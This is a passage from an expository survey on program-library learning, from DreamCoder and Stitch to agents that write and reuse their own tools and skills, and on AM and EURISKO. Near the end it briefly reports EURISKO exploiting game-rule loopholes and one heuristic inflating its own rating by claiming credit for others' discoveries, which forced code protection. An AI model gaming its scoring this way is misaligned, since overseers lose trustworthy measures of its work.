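The designers chose the primitives for each domain. For drawing, these included loops, arithmetic on angles, and a way to save the pen's position and return to it. They gave the language a type system, which rules out programs with errors such as adding a number to a list. They also chose a network suited to each kind of input, such as images. Even in the Lisp run, they supplied a means of recursion, as Schmidhuber had for OOPS, but DreamCoder had to find the useful patterns of recursion itself.

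The choice of tasks may have been the biggest contribution. DreamCoder doesn't need them in order, because it keeps returning to tasks it has failed. Nor does each subroutine need its own task, as long as it forms part of several programs the system can already find. But Ellis and colleagues say the set must run from tasks that tiny programs can solve up to hard ones, and the same functions must be useful throughout. Easy list problems mixed with hard graph problems would not work, because nothing the system learned from the lists would help with the graphs. Whoever assembles a suitable set has already judged which easy problems lead to the hard ones.

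### Stitch

DreamCoder's rewriting becomes impractical for large collections of long programs. Bowers, Olausson and colleagues (2022), in *Top-Down Synthesis for Library Learning*, present a faster tool, Stitch, which skips the rewriting and searches directly for the best pattern. A pattern's score is roughly its size multiplied by the number of places where it fits. One of their examples has three programs that contain these expressions:

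- `(+ 3 (* (+ 2 4) 2))`
- `(+ 3 (* 4 (+ 3 x)))`
- `(+ 3 (* x (+ 2 1)))`

The best pattern is `(+ 3 (* a b))`, three plus a product. Stitch starts with a blank and fills it in step by step, passing through partial patterns such as `(+ 3 ?)`. Filling in a blank never makes a pattern fit in more places, so the total size of everything that `(+ 3 ?)` fits is an upper limit on what any completed version could save. If Stitch already has a pattern that saves more than this limit, it skips every completion of `(+ 3 ?)`.

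On DreamCoder's own programs, Stitch usually found libraries that compressed as well as DreamCoder's or better, while running 1,000 to 10,000 times faster and using about a hundredth of the memory. Bowers and colleagues also ran Stitch on eight collections of 250 longer programs, which were too large for DreamCoder. Within about a minute, it found libraries that shortened held-out programs by a factor of 2.6 to 11.6, depending on the collection.

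Stitch compares programs only by how they are written. It treats 7 × 2 and 2 × 7 as different, and it can't find `map` from the two list programs because their shared part appears only after rewriting. Running one round of DreamCoder's rewriting first lets Stitch find many such functions, still with less than 2% of the computing time. Other tools build in rules of algebra, as *Numerical Superoptimization for Library Learning* (2026) does for libraries of mathematical functions.

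### LILO

*LILO* (Grand, Wong and colleagues, 2023) uses a language model, OpenAI's Codex, to propose programs from an English description of the task, alongside a DreamCoder-style search. Stitch then picks out the functions worth keeping, and a second language model gives each one a name and a short description. In string editing, for example, Codex wrote programs that referred to vowels. Stitch extracted the shared expression "a or e or i or o or u", and the second model named it `vowel_regex`. A blind search would have had to look through 26^5 combinations of letters, about 12 million, to find it.

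Grand and colleagues compared versions of the system on held-out tasks. The table gives the average percentage solved over three runs.

| System | String editing | Questions about scenes | Drawing |
|---|---|---|---|
| DreamCoder, with task descriptions | 43.9 | 94.5 | 28.5 |
| Language model, no library | 76.1 | 88.7 | 32.1 |
| Language model and search, no library | 76.6 | 96.4 | 37.8 |
| Language model and library, functions unnamed | 53.2 | 85.8 | 21.0 |
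| Language model and library, functions named | 62.9 | 88.0 | 21.0 |
| LILO: language model, search and named library | 77.1 | 96.8 | 49.0 |

LILO scores highest in every domain, but the library accounts for little of its lead. The fairest comparison is with a version that has the language model and the search but no library. LILO beats it by less than half a point in two domains. The lead is 11 points on drawing, but LILO's results there varied so much between runs (a standard deviation of 22 points) that three runs are too few to tell whether the library helped. Without the search, adding a library made the language model perform worse. Stitch labels its functions with numbers, such as `fn_42`, and the model had trouble determining when to use them. Giving the functions names improved results on strings and scenes, but the model still did worse than it did without a library.

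The same libraries were much more useful to a plain search with no language model and no task descriptions. Grand and colleagues froze each library before running this search. With only the original primitives, the search solved 22% of the string tasks, 29% of the scene tasks and 1% of the drawings. With LILO's library, it solved 64%, 93% and 41%.

A library can greatly improve a weak prior and still add little to a strong one. A language model has learned many common building blocks from human code, and it uses them more easily in their familiar form than in a newly invented vocabulary. Whether later agents benefit from writing their own tools is a separate question, because they work in ordinary programming languages and use much stronger models.

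### Compression since 2025

Kovačič, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Refactoring Codebases through Library Design*, apply the criterion to Python. Their system, Librarian, uses a language model to propose eight ways to rewrite a few related programs around a shared library. Librarian discards any rewrite that passes fewer tests than the originals and keeps the one with the shortest description. A second language model measures description length by how well it predicts the library, and then the programs given the library. This discourages code that is short but cryptic.

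On sets of 30 solutions to programming-contest problems, Librarian cut the description length by 47%, and the rewritten programs passed slightly more tests than the originals. Each library had about ten functions. The programs called each function about five times on average, but used 38% of them only once. With a library chosen in this way, GPT-3.5 solved 69.9% of new, simple drawing tasks, compared with 49.3% with a library from an earlier method, REGAL. Kovačič and colleagues warn that greater compression may not mean more reuse in larger projects.

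Their warning points to the criterion's main weakness, its reliance on past solutions alone. Hernandez Cano, Zareski and colleagues (2026), in *Prospective Compression in Human Abstraction Learning*, tested this with 60 people who built black-and-white patterns from simple shapes and could save any intermediate pattern as a helper. In one experiment, each target extended an earlier one. Both people and a DreamCoder-style rule that compressed past solutions chose helpers nearly as good as those the rule would have chosen with hindsight. In the other experiment, the targets came in groups of four that shared a hidden part, so it helped to predict what the next targets would need. People's helpers compressed the full series better than those chosen by the rule or by GPT-5.2 at its low reasoning setting.

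The study identifies a gap but doesn't include a program that predicts future tasks to fill it. Even choosing helpers for past tasks is hard in general. Hernandez Cano and colleagues prove that finding the single best helper is NP-complete even for a very simple kind of program, which means that no known method is fast in every case. Choosing several is harder still because they overlap. *Library learning with e-graphs on jazz harmony* (2026) therefore compares whole combinations of functions, counting the space each takes up as well as the space it saves.

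Compression can also find nothing to keep. *REFACTOR-VLA* (2026) applied it to robots and found three reusable patterns in the wording of the robot's tasks, but none in the robot's movements at any of the five thresholds tested.

### How failure shows

When this stage fails, the library grows but solutions to new tasks get no shorter and the system finds them no faster. Library size is therefore a poor measure of progress. The length of old solutions can also mislead, because a system that stores every solution whole can rewrite each old program as a single call. This only moves the code into the library and makes the next task no easier. The total length of the library and programs includes the moved code, so it is a better measure of compression, and held-out tasks show whether the library helps solve new problems.

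In the pattern experiments, people kept solving targets in three to five steps as the targets became more complex, because their helpers grew as well. In the first experiment, the number of basic operations in each target rose by about 0.9 per trial. A search without a library reached its computing limit at the seventh target.

Kovačič and colleagues asked coding agents from early 2025 to merge similar projects around a shared library. In every case they list, the code's description grew to between 1.2 and 9.1 times its original length. Sometimes an agent wrote a library, imported it, and then rewrote the same code instead of calling the library.

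Each call becomes harder to choose as the library grows, so counting calls isn't enough either. *SkillZip* (2026) measures this for agents that look up stored skills, which are short procedures or instructions. One retrieval method's first choice was the right skill for 72.1% of test questions when the collection held 200 skills, and for 41.8% of the same questions when it held 100,000. As the collection grew, the method more often picked a skill on the right topic that did the wrong thing.

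Builders can slow this growth by deleting and merging. *SCAFFOLD* (2026), a system for agents that use websites, shortens its library every second round and removes skills that were not used in any recent success. In *Demystifying the Autoresearch Harness* (2026), a study of agents that improve machine-learning code, merging slowed the library's growth but sometimes removed details needed for a particular task.

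## Reusing tools: do agents benefit from the ones they write?

A language model needs only a few seconds to write a program that reads a spreadsheet, so an agent could rewrite the program each time it's needed. Keeping the program saves that effort, and a program that has worked before is less likely to fail. But the agent then has to store it, find it again and recognise when it applies. DreamCoder's functions were worth keeping because each took a long search to find. Keeping a tool that a model can quickly rewrite saves much less, so it isn't obvious that agents benefit from keeping theirs.

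### The loop

An agent that keeps its own tools usually works like this:

1. **Write.** When no existing tool fits the task, the agent writes one, usually in Python.
2. **Test.** It runs the tool and checks at least that it doesn't crash.
3. **Store.** It saves the tool with a name and a description.
4. **Retrieve.** For each new task, it searches the descriptions and loads the tools that seem relevant.
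5. **Repair.** When a tool fails, the agent reads the error and rewrites the tool. It may also merge tools that do the same job.

Some agents keep written skills instead, sometimes with scripts attached. *SoK* (Jiang, Li et al., 2026), a survey of such systems, defines a skill by four parts: a condition for when to use it, a procedure, a condition for when to stop, and an interface through which other code can call it. Without the first part, the agent can't tell which tasks the skill is for.

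The best-known early example is Voyager, a 2023 agent that plays Minecraft. One part of Voyager proposes increasingly hard tasks. When the agent judges that it has completed a new task, the code it used becomes a candidate for the library.

### The Yunjue Agent

The Yunjue Agent (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026, *Yunjue Agent Tech Report*) starts with an empty tool library and has no access to the correct answers. It is built mainly from one model, Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which plays several roles. A Manager picks tools from the library for each question. If a tool it needs is missing, it asks a Tool Developer to write one. An Executor then works on the question and can stop to request another tool. The system handles questions in batches of 16, and after each batch it merges each group of similar tools into one. Its main test of a tool is whether the program runs without an error, which doesn't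 show that the output is right.

Li and colleagues compared the Yunjue Agent's scores with published scores for Gemini 3 Pro equipped with web search and a Python interpreter. The agent scored 48.0% against Gemini's 45.8% on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 expert-level questions. It scored 73.5% against 56.6% on DeepSearchQA, which requires web research, and 65.0% against 49.9% on FinSearchComp, a test of financial research. These gains could come from any part of the harness, not only from the library.

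A more controlled test used 200 questions and ran both setups on GPT-5. With its library, the agent answered between 47.5% and 51.5% correctly, depending on the batch size. GPT-5 with only a Python interpreter, starting afresh on each question, answered 40.0% correctly. About 18% of its code runs failed, compared with less than 1% of the agent's tool calls. It also used 518 tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes) per call, compared with the agent's 108 to 188. Li and colleagues think the failed code cluttered the model's context and made its reasoning worse.

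That would be a benefit of having tools, but it may not come from reusing them. The interpreter version lacked both the library and the separate Tool Developer. A fairer comparison would be an agent that writes tools the same way but discards them after each question.

Better evidence of reuse comes from moving the agent to new tests. Li and colleagues ran four tests twice, once with an empty library and once with the 97 tools the agent had written for Humanity's Last Exam.

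| Test | Questions | Score, empty library | Tools written | Score, exam tools | New tools written |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSearchQA | 900 | 73.5 | 34 | 74.6 | 23 |
| FinSearchComp | 391 | 65.0 | 18 | 65.4 | 8 |
| xbench, science questions | 100 | 76.5 | 13 | 80.2 | 0 |
| xbench, web research | 100 | 59.7 | 16 | 60.6 | 0 |

With the old tools available, the agent wrote 31 new ones instead of 81, but its scores rose by only 0.4 to 3.7 points. Reuse saved work but did little to extend what the agent could solve.

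The kind of tools in the library helps explain this. The agent most often used tools that search the web, fetch a page's text and evaluate arithmetic. Li and colleagues say these emerged spontaneously, but their prompt for the Manager asked for general tools, gave `web_search`, `fetch_web_text` and `eval_math_expression` as examples, and forbade tools that merely combine existing ones. The Yunjue library is therefore flat by design, whereas DreamCoder learned to sort by building functions on top of other functions.

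### Does the library converge?

Li and colleagues track convergence by dividing the number of tools written so far by the number of tool calls so far. On Humanity's Last Exam, this ratio levelled off after about 1,000 questions. The agent wrote another burst of tools between questions 2,000 and 2,400, when the questions shifted from mostly mathematics to social science and other fields.

A falling ratio is weak evidence, because it falls whenever the agent writes fewer tools per call than its average so far. Suppose an agent makes ten calls per question and writes 50 tools during the first 1,000 questions and 45 during the next 1,000. The ratio drops from 5 tools per thousand calls to 4.75, even though the library has nearly doubled. Li and colleagues prove that the ratio tends to zero, but their proof assumes the number of tools levels off.

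In a more useful test, they saved copies of the library at 10%, 40%, 70% and 100% of the way through the exam, then tried each copy on 200 questions with tool-writing switched off. Accuracy rose sharply between the 10% and 40% copies and only slightly after that. For this exam, the library does converge, in the sense that later tools add little. This is convenient for a builder, who can stop making new tools, but a system bootstrapping its way to harder problems would have to keep finding tools that help.

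### Libraries that systems hardly reuse

The LEGO-Prover and TroVE papers both reported higher scores in mathematics after their systems learned libraries of their own. LEGO-Prover turns English proofs into formal ones that the proof checker Isabelle can verify. While one part of it writes proofs, another proves small general results, called lemmas, and stores them for later use. TroVE answers questions by writing Python programs. It makes 15 attempts at each question and takes the most common answer. In five attempts it ignores the library, in five it writes a new function for the library, and in five it uses functions already there.

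*Library Learning Doesn't* (Berlot-Attwell, Rudzicz and Si, 2024) counted how often these systems reused a tool. LEGO-Prover learned over 20,000 lemmas. Only 1,233 of them were in the model's prompt when it solved a problem, and only one appeared word for word in two solutions. TroVE learned 15 functions, not counting import statements. It reused a test for prime numbers in two correct answers and a test for perfect squares in one, which makes three successful reuses in 3,201 questions.

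Berlot-Attwell and colleagues then made reuse impossible. When they gave every problem a separate library, LEGO-Prover solved only one problem fewer, though they could afford to try this on just 12 problems. When they removed TroVE's access to its library but kept all 15 attempts, it did better in three of the four subjects they tested, and the improvement was statistically significant in two. They credit the original gains to self-correction, where the model retries failed steps, and self-consistency, where it takes a majority vote over several attempts.

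A follow-up, *LLM Library Learning Fails* (Berlot-Attwell, Rudzicz and Si, 2025), ran LEGO-Prover with newer models. In 189 successful proofs by GPT-4o mini, it found no lemma copied into a second proof and only one mentioned by name in a second. That mention was in a faulty step, which the system's built-in repair rules replaced before the final version. The model did use lemmas, naming at least one it had retrieved in 47 of the 189 proofs, but it almost never used the same one for two problems.

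They also checked for looser reuse, where the model adapts an old lemma instead of copying it. Lemmas the system had retrieved were no more likely to resemble parts of two different proofs than lemmas it had not retrieved.

LEGO-Prover still appeared to beat a simpler method, Draft-Sketch-Prove, which just repeatedly asks the model for a proof. But each LEGO-Prover attempt costs about six times as much, or 14 times as much with the reasoning model o3-mini, largely because of its work on lemmas. The table shows the percentage of problems solved.

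| Model | Share of test set used | Draft-Sketch-Prove | LEGO-Prover, same number of attempts | LEGO-Prover, same computing budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | All | 35.9 | 25.8 | 17.5 |
| GPT-4o | 20% | 23.1 | 29.3 | 23.8 |
| o3-mini | 10% | 19.4 | 27.8 | 15.3 |

With equal attempts, LEGO-Prover leads on two of the three models. With equal budgets, its lead disappears.

This evidence comes from only two systems, using models from 2023 to early 2025. The problems may also have had too little in common for reusable tools to help. Berlot-Attwell and colleagues suspect that Python's standard libraries already contain most of what TroVE's questions share. If so, even a perfect tool-builder would have found few tools worth keeping.

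### Advice written before the attempt

A model's own tools may also fail to help because they contain no information the model didn't already have. Two studies from 2026 are relevant because in both, the model wrote its advice before trying the task.

In *SkillsBench*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave agents 87 professional tasks in areas such as finance, cybersecurity and natural science, each with an automatic pass-or-fail test. The agents worked either without skills or with skills written by people. Three of the agents were also tested with skills that one session wrote and a fresh session used. The writing session could read the task and inspect its files, but was told not to solve it. The table gives the percentage of tasks passed.

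| Agent | No skills | Its own skills | Human-written skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with Opus 4.7 | 43.0 | 34.9 | 61.2 |
| Codex with GPT-5.5 | 46.8 | 35.5 | 66.5 |
| Gemini CLI with Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36.0 | 24.5 | 60.8 |

Skills the agents wrote lowered the pass rate by 8.1 to 11.5 points, while human-written skills raised it by 18.2 to 24.8. In an earlier version of the benchmark, which Jiang and colleagues cite, self-written skills lowered it by only 1.3 points.

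Li and colleagues read a small set of runs to find out what went wrong. In ten of the twelve Codex and Gemini CLI runs they checked, the agent never opened or mentioned its skills. Unopened files shouldn't lower a score, so some of the drop remains unexplained. With Claude Code, writing the skills sometimes took effort away from the task. In one run, the agent produced a correct 3D file while exploring during the skill-writing session, but left it in a temporary folder because it had instructions not to solve the task, and the run ended without an answer.

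Some skills also contained errors stated as fact. One gave the units of a 3D scan as millimetres, and the agent in the next session relied on this and got the object's mass wrong by a factor of a thousand. The task was arguably ambiguous, since the benchmark's organisers later changed the test to accept millimetres too. The clearest success came from a skill that listed the exact components to fix, so it gave the answer to one task but was no use for any other.

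Human-written skills probably help less in everyday use than they did here. The organisers rejected tasks where the skills made no measurable difference, and they chose skills from the top quarter for quality. But these skills contained knowledge that the models lacked or failed to apply. One included the name of the statistical method that US government hydrologists use to estimate flood risk, and the average pass rate on its task rose from 1.9% to 68.5%.

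Bek, Bok and Sun (2026), in *Knowledge or Calculator?*, found a similar gap in finance. They scored agents from 0 to 1 on tasks such as building a portfolio or testing how it would fare in a crisis. Eight models averaged 0.366 without skills. Self-written skills added 0.005, and human-written packages added 0.162.

In this study, the agent had to write one to three documents about the task and then solve it, all within 12 turns. It had made no earlier attempt and had no record of other tasks. It opened its own documents in 97.7% of cases, so it had no trouble finding them. The documents raised the typical number of tokens per task from about 20,000 to 40,000.

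The comparison between 0.005 and 0.162 makes self-written advice look worse than it is, because the human-written packages also contained working calculators. When Bek and colleagues tested the parts separately, the documents added 0.056 and the calculators added 0.195. The calculators did better without the documents because reading used up turns that the agent needed for calculating. Part of the documents' benefit came from a list of the exact labels that the scoring program would accept.

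The fair comparison for self-written documents is therefore with 0.056. In a smaller follow-up with four models, where agents could read their documents in full, self-written documents added 0.039, and comparable human-written documents scored another 0.066 higher. Writing advice first may help agents a little, but much less than good advice from someone who knows the field.

### Skills distilled from experience

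An agent that has tried a task may have learned something that was not in the model's training data, such as which actions the environment rejects. *SkillOS* (Ouyang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested skills, which are short text files, that record such lessons. A frozen model, the executor, does the tasks. After each task, a second model, the curator, reads the full record of what the executor did and the executor's own judgement of whether it succeeded, then adds, edits or deletes skills.

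Ouyang and colleagues trained the curator, a small open model called Qwen3-8B, by reinforcement learning. In training, it worked through groups of related tasks, starting each group with no skills. Its reward depended mainly on how often the executor succeeded at the later tasks in the group. This favors skills that help with future tasks, whereas DreamCoder's compression rule uses only past solutions.

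Ouyang and colleagues tested the system on tasks outside the training set. The library kept growing during the test, but the curator had no access to the correct answers. The table gives success rates in per cent, averaged over three runs.

| Test | Executor | No library | Untrained Qwen3-8B curator | Untrained Gemini 2.5 Pro curator | Trained Qwen3-8B curator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Household tasks in a text world (ALFWorld) | Qwen3-8B | 47.9 | 53.1 | 50.7 | 61.2 |
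| | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.4 | 70.7 | 79.3 | 80.2 |
| Online shopping (WebShop) | Qwen3-8B | 9.8 | 13.6 | 13.2 | 16.5 |
| | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 38.4 | 39.6 | 41.0 | 41.3 |
| Mathematics and science questions | Qwen3-8B | 69.6 | 68.9 | 67.4 | 73.8 |
| | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 81.8 | 84.6 | 85.4 | 88.6 |

The trained curator improved every result, and the largest gains were 13 to 14 points on household tasks. The small executor also needed fewer steps on those tasks, averaging 18.9 instead of 21.1. Some other differences are too small to mean much, since results on household tasks often varied by three or four points between runs.

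Skills written from experience helped less reliably when the curator was untrained. When Qwen3-8B was the executor, both untrained curators slightly worsened its answers to the mathematics and science questions. On household tasks, however, Gemini 2.5 Pro came close to the trained curator when it wrote skills for itself, raising its score from 66.4% to 79.3%. So a model can gain from skills it writes without any training, if it writes them after seeing what happened.

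The household tasks are also a favourable case because they come in only six types, such as heating or cleaning an object, so a lesson from one task soon applies to another. When Ouyang and colleagues trained the curator on random sequences of tasks instead of related groups, the small executor's score fell from 61.2% to 57.3%.

### When a tool pays for itself

Whether a tool is worth keeping depends on how often the agent will need it. Suppose, with invented figures, that:

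- building and testing the tool takes 20,000 tokens;
- listing it in the agent's prompt takes 50 tokens per task, over 300 tasks;
- each use saves 2,000 tokens.

The listing costs 50 × 300 = 15,000 tokens, so the total cost is 35,000. The tool breaks even after 35,000 / 2,000 = 17.5 uses, which means 18 in practice, or 6% of the tasks. In general, the number of uses needed is

(building cost + listing cost per task × number of tasks) / saving per use

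A longer run of tasks spreads out the tokens used to build a tool, but listing the tool takes more tokens in every task. However many tasks there are, the agent has to use this tool in at least one task in 40 to save as many tokens as listing it takes. Useful tools also have to make up for failed ones. If only one in four is useful, it has to save the 140,000 tokens that all four took, which requires 70 uses. LEGO-Prover's lemmas and TroVE's functions were used far less often than this.

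The saving per use may also be much smaller than 2,000 tokens. In the 200-question test of the Yunjue Agent, a tool call used 330 to 410 fewer tokens than a call to the Python interpreter. At 400 tokens saved per call, the tool in the example would need 88 calls to break even. The Yunjue Agent cost $0.59 to $0.74 per question and the interpreter version cost $0.71, so the tools saved little or no money.

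The calculation assumes that the agent would have solved the task anyway. A tool that turns a failure into a success may justify using far more resources. Training must also save more resources than it uses. Training the SkillOS curator for household tasks took about three days on 16 high-end processors, which makes sense only if many similar tasks will follow.

### Signs of real reuse

Several signs are more telling than the size of the library:

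- The same tool contributes to correct answers on several different tasks. It has to matter to the final answer, unlike the one lemma name that LEGO-Prover repeated in a faulty step.
- The score drops when the agent loses access to earlier tools but can still write new ones, with the same number of attempts and the same computing budget.
- A frozen copy of the library helps on held-out tasks, and later copies help more than earlier ones. Once they stop doing so, the library may still be useful, but it is no longer compounding.
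- The agent uses a large share of its library while loading only a few tools for each task. In SkillOS, training increased the share of skills in use and reduced the number per task.

The tools also have to work together. Bek and colleagues had GPT-4.1 use human-written skills to carry out nine linked investment tasks, starting from a client's rules and ending with a portfolio. The portfolio met the rules in all 33 runs when they supplied the correct input at every stage, but in none when each stage used the agent's earlier output. The agent had misread the rules at the first stage, and its later checks compared the portfolio with that faulty version, so they all passed.

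## Forming new concepts: the lesson of AM and EURISKO

An agent that writes itself a tool for searching the web needs fewer steps to do something it could already do, but it still describes its tasks in the same terms. At the next stage, a system has to come up with new terms.

LEX, a program from the early 1980s that learned to solve integrals, had no terms for "odd" and "even", as Epstein explains in *Knowledge Representation in Automated Scientific Discovery*. The best way to integrate a power of a sine depends on whether the exponent is odd or even. Without these terms, a system has to learn separate rules for the third power, the fifth, and so on, instead of a single rule that covers all odd exponents, including ones it has never seen.

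LEX lacked the concept of an odd number, though any general-purpose language can express a test for one in a line or two. If the system runs such a test only to get an answer, the test is just a tool. It becomes part of the system's vocabulary when the system can also use it to state rules, ask questions ("which odd numbers are squares?") and define further concepts.

### AM

Douglas Lenat wrote AM, the best-known early program for forming concepts, for his PhD at Stanford in the mid-1970s. According to Lenat's *AM article for AI Handbook* (1979), AM started with 115 concepts from set theory and related areas, including sets, lists and equality but not numbers. Each concept was a record with 25 slots for details such as its definition, examples, generalisations and worth. Definitions were short Lisp programs that tested whether something was an example of the concept.

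AM also had about 250 heuristics, or rules of thumb, each with a condition and an action. A heuristic could fill in a slot, create a concept, or add a task to AM's agenda along with reasons for doing it. AM used the reasons to rate the tasks and always worked on the highest-rated one.

It got from lists to numbers in four steps:

1. AM looked for examples of equality by testing random pairs of objects. Very few pairs were equal.
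2. One heuristic said that if a test nearly always fails, a weaker version may be more interesting. AM weakened the test in several ways, and one of the results checked only whether two lists had the same length.
3. An operation called CANONIZE then looked for a function f such that two lists x and y have the same length exactly when f(x) and f(y) are equal. Replacing every item with the symbol T does this, since (a b c) and (x y z) both become (T T T).
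4. Lenat gave these lists of Ts the name "numbers".

AM then defined addition, reached multiplication in four ways, and inverted multiplication to get the divisors of a number. A heuristic about extreme cases led it to look at numbers with very few divisors. It found no numbers with zero divisors, only the number 1 with one divisor, 24 numbers with two, and 11 with three. All 11 were squares of numbers with exactly two divisors. AM therefore raised the ratings of the groups with two and three divisors, and the person watching renamed the first group "Primes".

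AM then conjectured that every number has a unique factorisation into primes, and that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes (Goldbach's conjecture). It could not prove anything. In a couple of hours it defined about 300 new concepts, about half of which were well known in mathematics.

Then AM's progress stalled. It never mastered remainders, "greater than" or exponentiation, and it never came close to fractions. Lenat thought this was because the heuristics were fixed. The further AM's concepts got from the ones it started with, the less the heuristics helped. EURISKO, which Lenat conceived in 1976, was meant to fix this by making heuristics into concepts too, so that the program could invent new heuristics in the same way as other concepts.

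### Why the same edits failed on heuristics

For years the plan didn't work. Lenat, in *EURISKO* (1983), explains that AM had really been searching through small Lisp programs. It edited a definition, assumed that the result defined some concept, and then looked for examples. One of its definitions, in simplified notation, was

`(AND (set? s) (every set? s))`

This tests whether s is a set whose members are all sets. If AM replaces "set" with "list", it gets

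`(AND (list? s) (every list? s))`

This defines a list of lists, which is a meaningful concept that AM can explore further.

A similar edit to a heuristic called H12 went badly. H12 had often succeeded, so another heuristic led EURISKO to generalise it. H12 had a quick test for whether it might be relevant to a task, made up of several conditions joined by AND. EURISKO changed the AND to OR. The new version passed the quick test much more often, but it was relevant no more often than before, and the test ran no faster. EURISKO deleted the new version and adopted a rule against replacing AND with OR in a heuristic's conditions.

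In mathematics the same edit would have been harmless, because changing "odd and square" to "odd or square" still gives a well-defined set of numbers, even if it isn't interesting. But a heuristic is useful only if its condition picks out situations where its action helps, and an edit to the condition that ignores the action is likely to make the heuristic less useful.

Lenat attributed the difference to Lisp. John McCarthy had designed the language around the foundations of mathematics, so many mathematical ideas are short Lisp programs, and a small change to one often gives another. But the conditions and actions of heuristics were large chunks of Lisp code, many of them over a page long, and edits to them "almost always produced useless" rules.

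This also changed his explanation of why AM stalled. As AM built concepts from other concepts, its definitions grew from a couple of lines to half a page, and small edits to them stopped producing anything sensible. New heuristics might have guided the edits better, but a new language that made the definitions short again might also have helped.

### EURISKO's slots

In EURISKO, Lenat solved the problem for heuristics by replacing their one large condition and one large action with dozens of small slots, each for a particular kind of test or action. For example, many heuristics printed something just before they finished, so Lenat's team created a slot called ThenFinallyPrint and moved the printing code into it. They did the same for other kinds of code until the average piece had shrunk from 60 lines to 3. After that, a high percentage of the heuristics produced by edits were valid.

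People did most of this work over about six years, but EURISKO also learned to add slots itself, about one for every seven heuristics it found. While it was designing computer chips, the slot for a device's parts filled up with dozens and sometimes hundreds of entries. EURISKO had a heuristic for splitting any slot with three times as many entries as average, so it replaced "Parts" with separate slots for categories such as gates and doped regions. This changed its vocabulary, because other rules could then refer to gates alone. Lenat considered such changes among the most important things EURISKO could do, though they were rare.

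| Domain | What people supplied | What EURISKO produced |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | AM's starting concepts and 50 heuristics that covered most of AM's 243 | About 1,000 candidate concepts in 500 hours, 200 of them interesting, including 11 valuable heuristics and 7 useful kinds of slot |
| Fleet design for a war game | 146 concepts, a starting fleet and daily supervision | The winning fleets in two national tournaments |
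| Chip design | Concepts for materials and circuits, and an expert's advice | A compact device that computes two logical functions at once |
| Lisp programming | Records describing 200 common functions | Occasional speedups and a bug in the Lisp system, among many useless or harmful edits |
| Simulated evolution | A simulation of competing animals | Rules for changing related traits together, which made evolution much faster than random mutation |
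| The board game Go | General strategies drawn from chess and bridge | Versions of those strategies for Go, but weak play |

The game was Traveller, in which players spend a trillion imaginary credits on a fleet of spaceships. Each ship has about 50 parameters with roughly ten values each, which allows some 10^50 designs. EURISKO simulated battles, compared winning fleets with losing ones, and turned the differences into design rules. Most of its opponents in the 1981 tournament brought about 20 large ships. EURISKO's fleet had 96, mostly slow and heavily armoured, with many small weapons. In a typical battle, EURISKO lost about 15 ships in the first exchange of fire and its opponent lost about 5. After four exchanges, the opponent had one ship left and EURISKO had 46.

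One general rule EURISKO found was to choose nearly extreme values, such as 96 ships when the limit was 100. The organisers changed the rules for 1982, which made much of the first design useless. Most of EURISKO's general heuristics still applied, though, and it won again with a very different fleet. This is a small example of an earlier discovery making a later one easier.

Lenat credited the win about 60% to himself and 40% to EURISKO. The program ran for 1,300 hours, and every morning he removed heuristics he thought were wrong and rewarded ones he liked. He also acknowledged that EURISKO had mostly found loopholes. For example, a hit on a crew reduced it to the next lower power of ten, so EURISKO put 101 people on ships that needed 99. The first hit then left 100, which was still enough.

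The results were weakest where EURISKO had to work with ordinary code. It found no powerful heuristics specific to set theory or number theory, and it succeeded in automatic programming only with functions that people had already divided into slots. Lenat also represented EURISKO's control loop in slots so that the program could improve it, but this "always resulted in bugs", which he blamed partly on the program's poor knowledge of programming. He had to protect some code from modification after one heuristic got a top rating by listing itself as a discoverer of other heuristics' conjectures.

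### Disputes about why AM worked

Ritchie and Hanna (1984), in *AM*, objected that the program performed impressively but Lenat's techniques were obscure, so other researchers would find it hard to build on his work. Lenat agreed that the field needed better reporting. He conceded that AM's code often merged several heuristics into one, so that there were really about 150, some of them very large. He also said that much of AM's power came from writing and testing small Lisp programs, which his thesis had not described fully enough. But he pointed out that his critics had correctly guessed how most of the unclear parts worked.

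In the same journal issue, Lenat and Brown's *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work* gave the explanation based on Lisp. The computer scientist Tom Dietterich was not convinced. In *Lenat's AM program* (1987), he noted that Lenat had by then credited or blamed heuristics, representation and general knowledge in turn, without rigorously testing any of them. Dietterich suspected that AM's operations for combining concepts happened to produce many interesting concepts, and that neither Lisp nor the heuristics mattered much. As evidence he cited a program by a student, Weimin Shen, that used brute force to apply a set of operations to some starting concepts. Shen's program found addition, multiplication, division, logarithms and even exponentiation, which AM had never mastered, and it did so without editing any definitions.

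Shen's result shows that much of elementary arithmetic is only a few steps from the right starting operations, whether or not the program uses Lisp. Shen chose his operations knowing what AM had found, so an arbitrary set might not do as well. His result weakens Lenat's explanation of AM's success, but not Lenat's evidence that the same kinds of edit failed on heuristics until he changed the representation.

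Researchers can now test these explanations on the original programs. In *Doug Lenat's source code for AM and EURISKO*, White_Flame (2023) reports finding the code in a public archive of old Stanford files. Another enthusiast has since run EURISKO with almost no changes.

### Closure

Ken Haase, a researcher at MIT, reimplemented much of AM and EURISKO in a program called CYRANO. In *Discovery Systems* (1986), he agreed that a good match between language and subject was important, but thought it did not fully explain what had gone wrong. AM's first definition of multiplication was one edit away from its starting concepts, and divisors were only five edits away, so an exhaustive search would have found both. It mattered more that AM formed concepts such as numbers and primes along the way, which gave it new things to search for.

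The process can continue only if each new concept can be an input to the procedure that formed it. In a second paper, also called *Discovery Systems*, Haase (1987) named this requirement closure. One of AM's heuristics that met it was to define the overlap of two concepts as a new concept if some but not most examples of one were also examples of the other. The overlap is itself a concept, so the heuristic can apply to it again.

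CANONIZE did not meet the requirement. It could detect only a few kinds of difference between lists, such as the order of their items or the presence of extra ones. Once it had turned every list into a row of Ts, it had no structure left to work on. AM used it only once, to get numbers, even though AM's best work was based on numbers.

CYRANO's version was meant to group all lists of the same length into a class and treat each class as an object. The program could then group these classes, which represent numbers. For instance, if it grouped all numbers that leave the same remainder when divided by 12, it would get the arithmetic of a clock face. In 1987 Haase expected this to happen but had not seen it.

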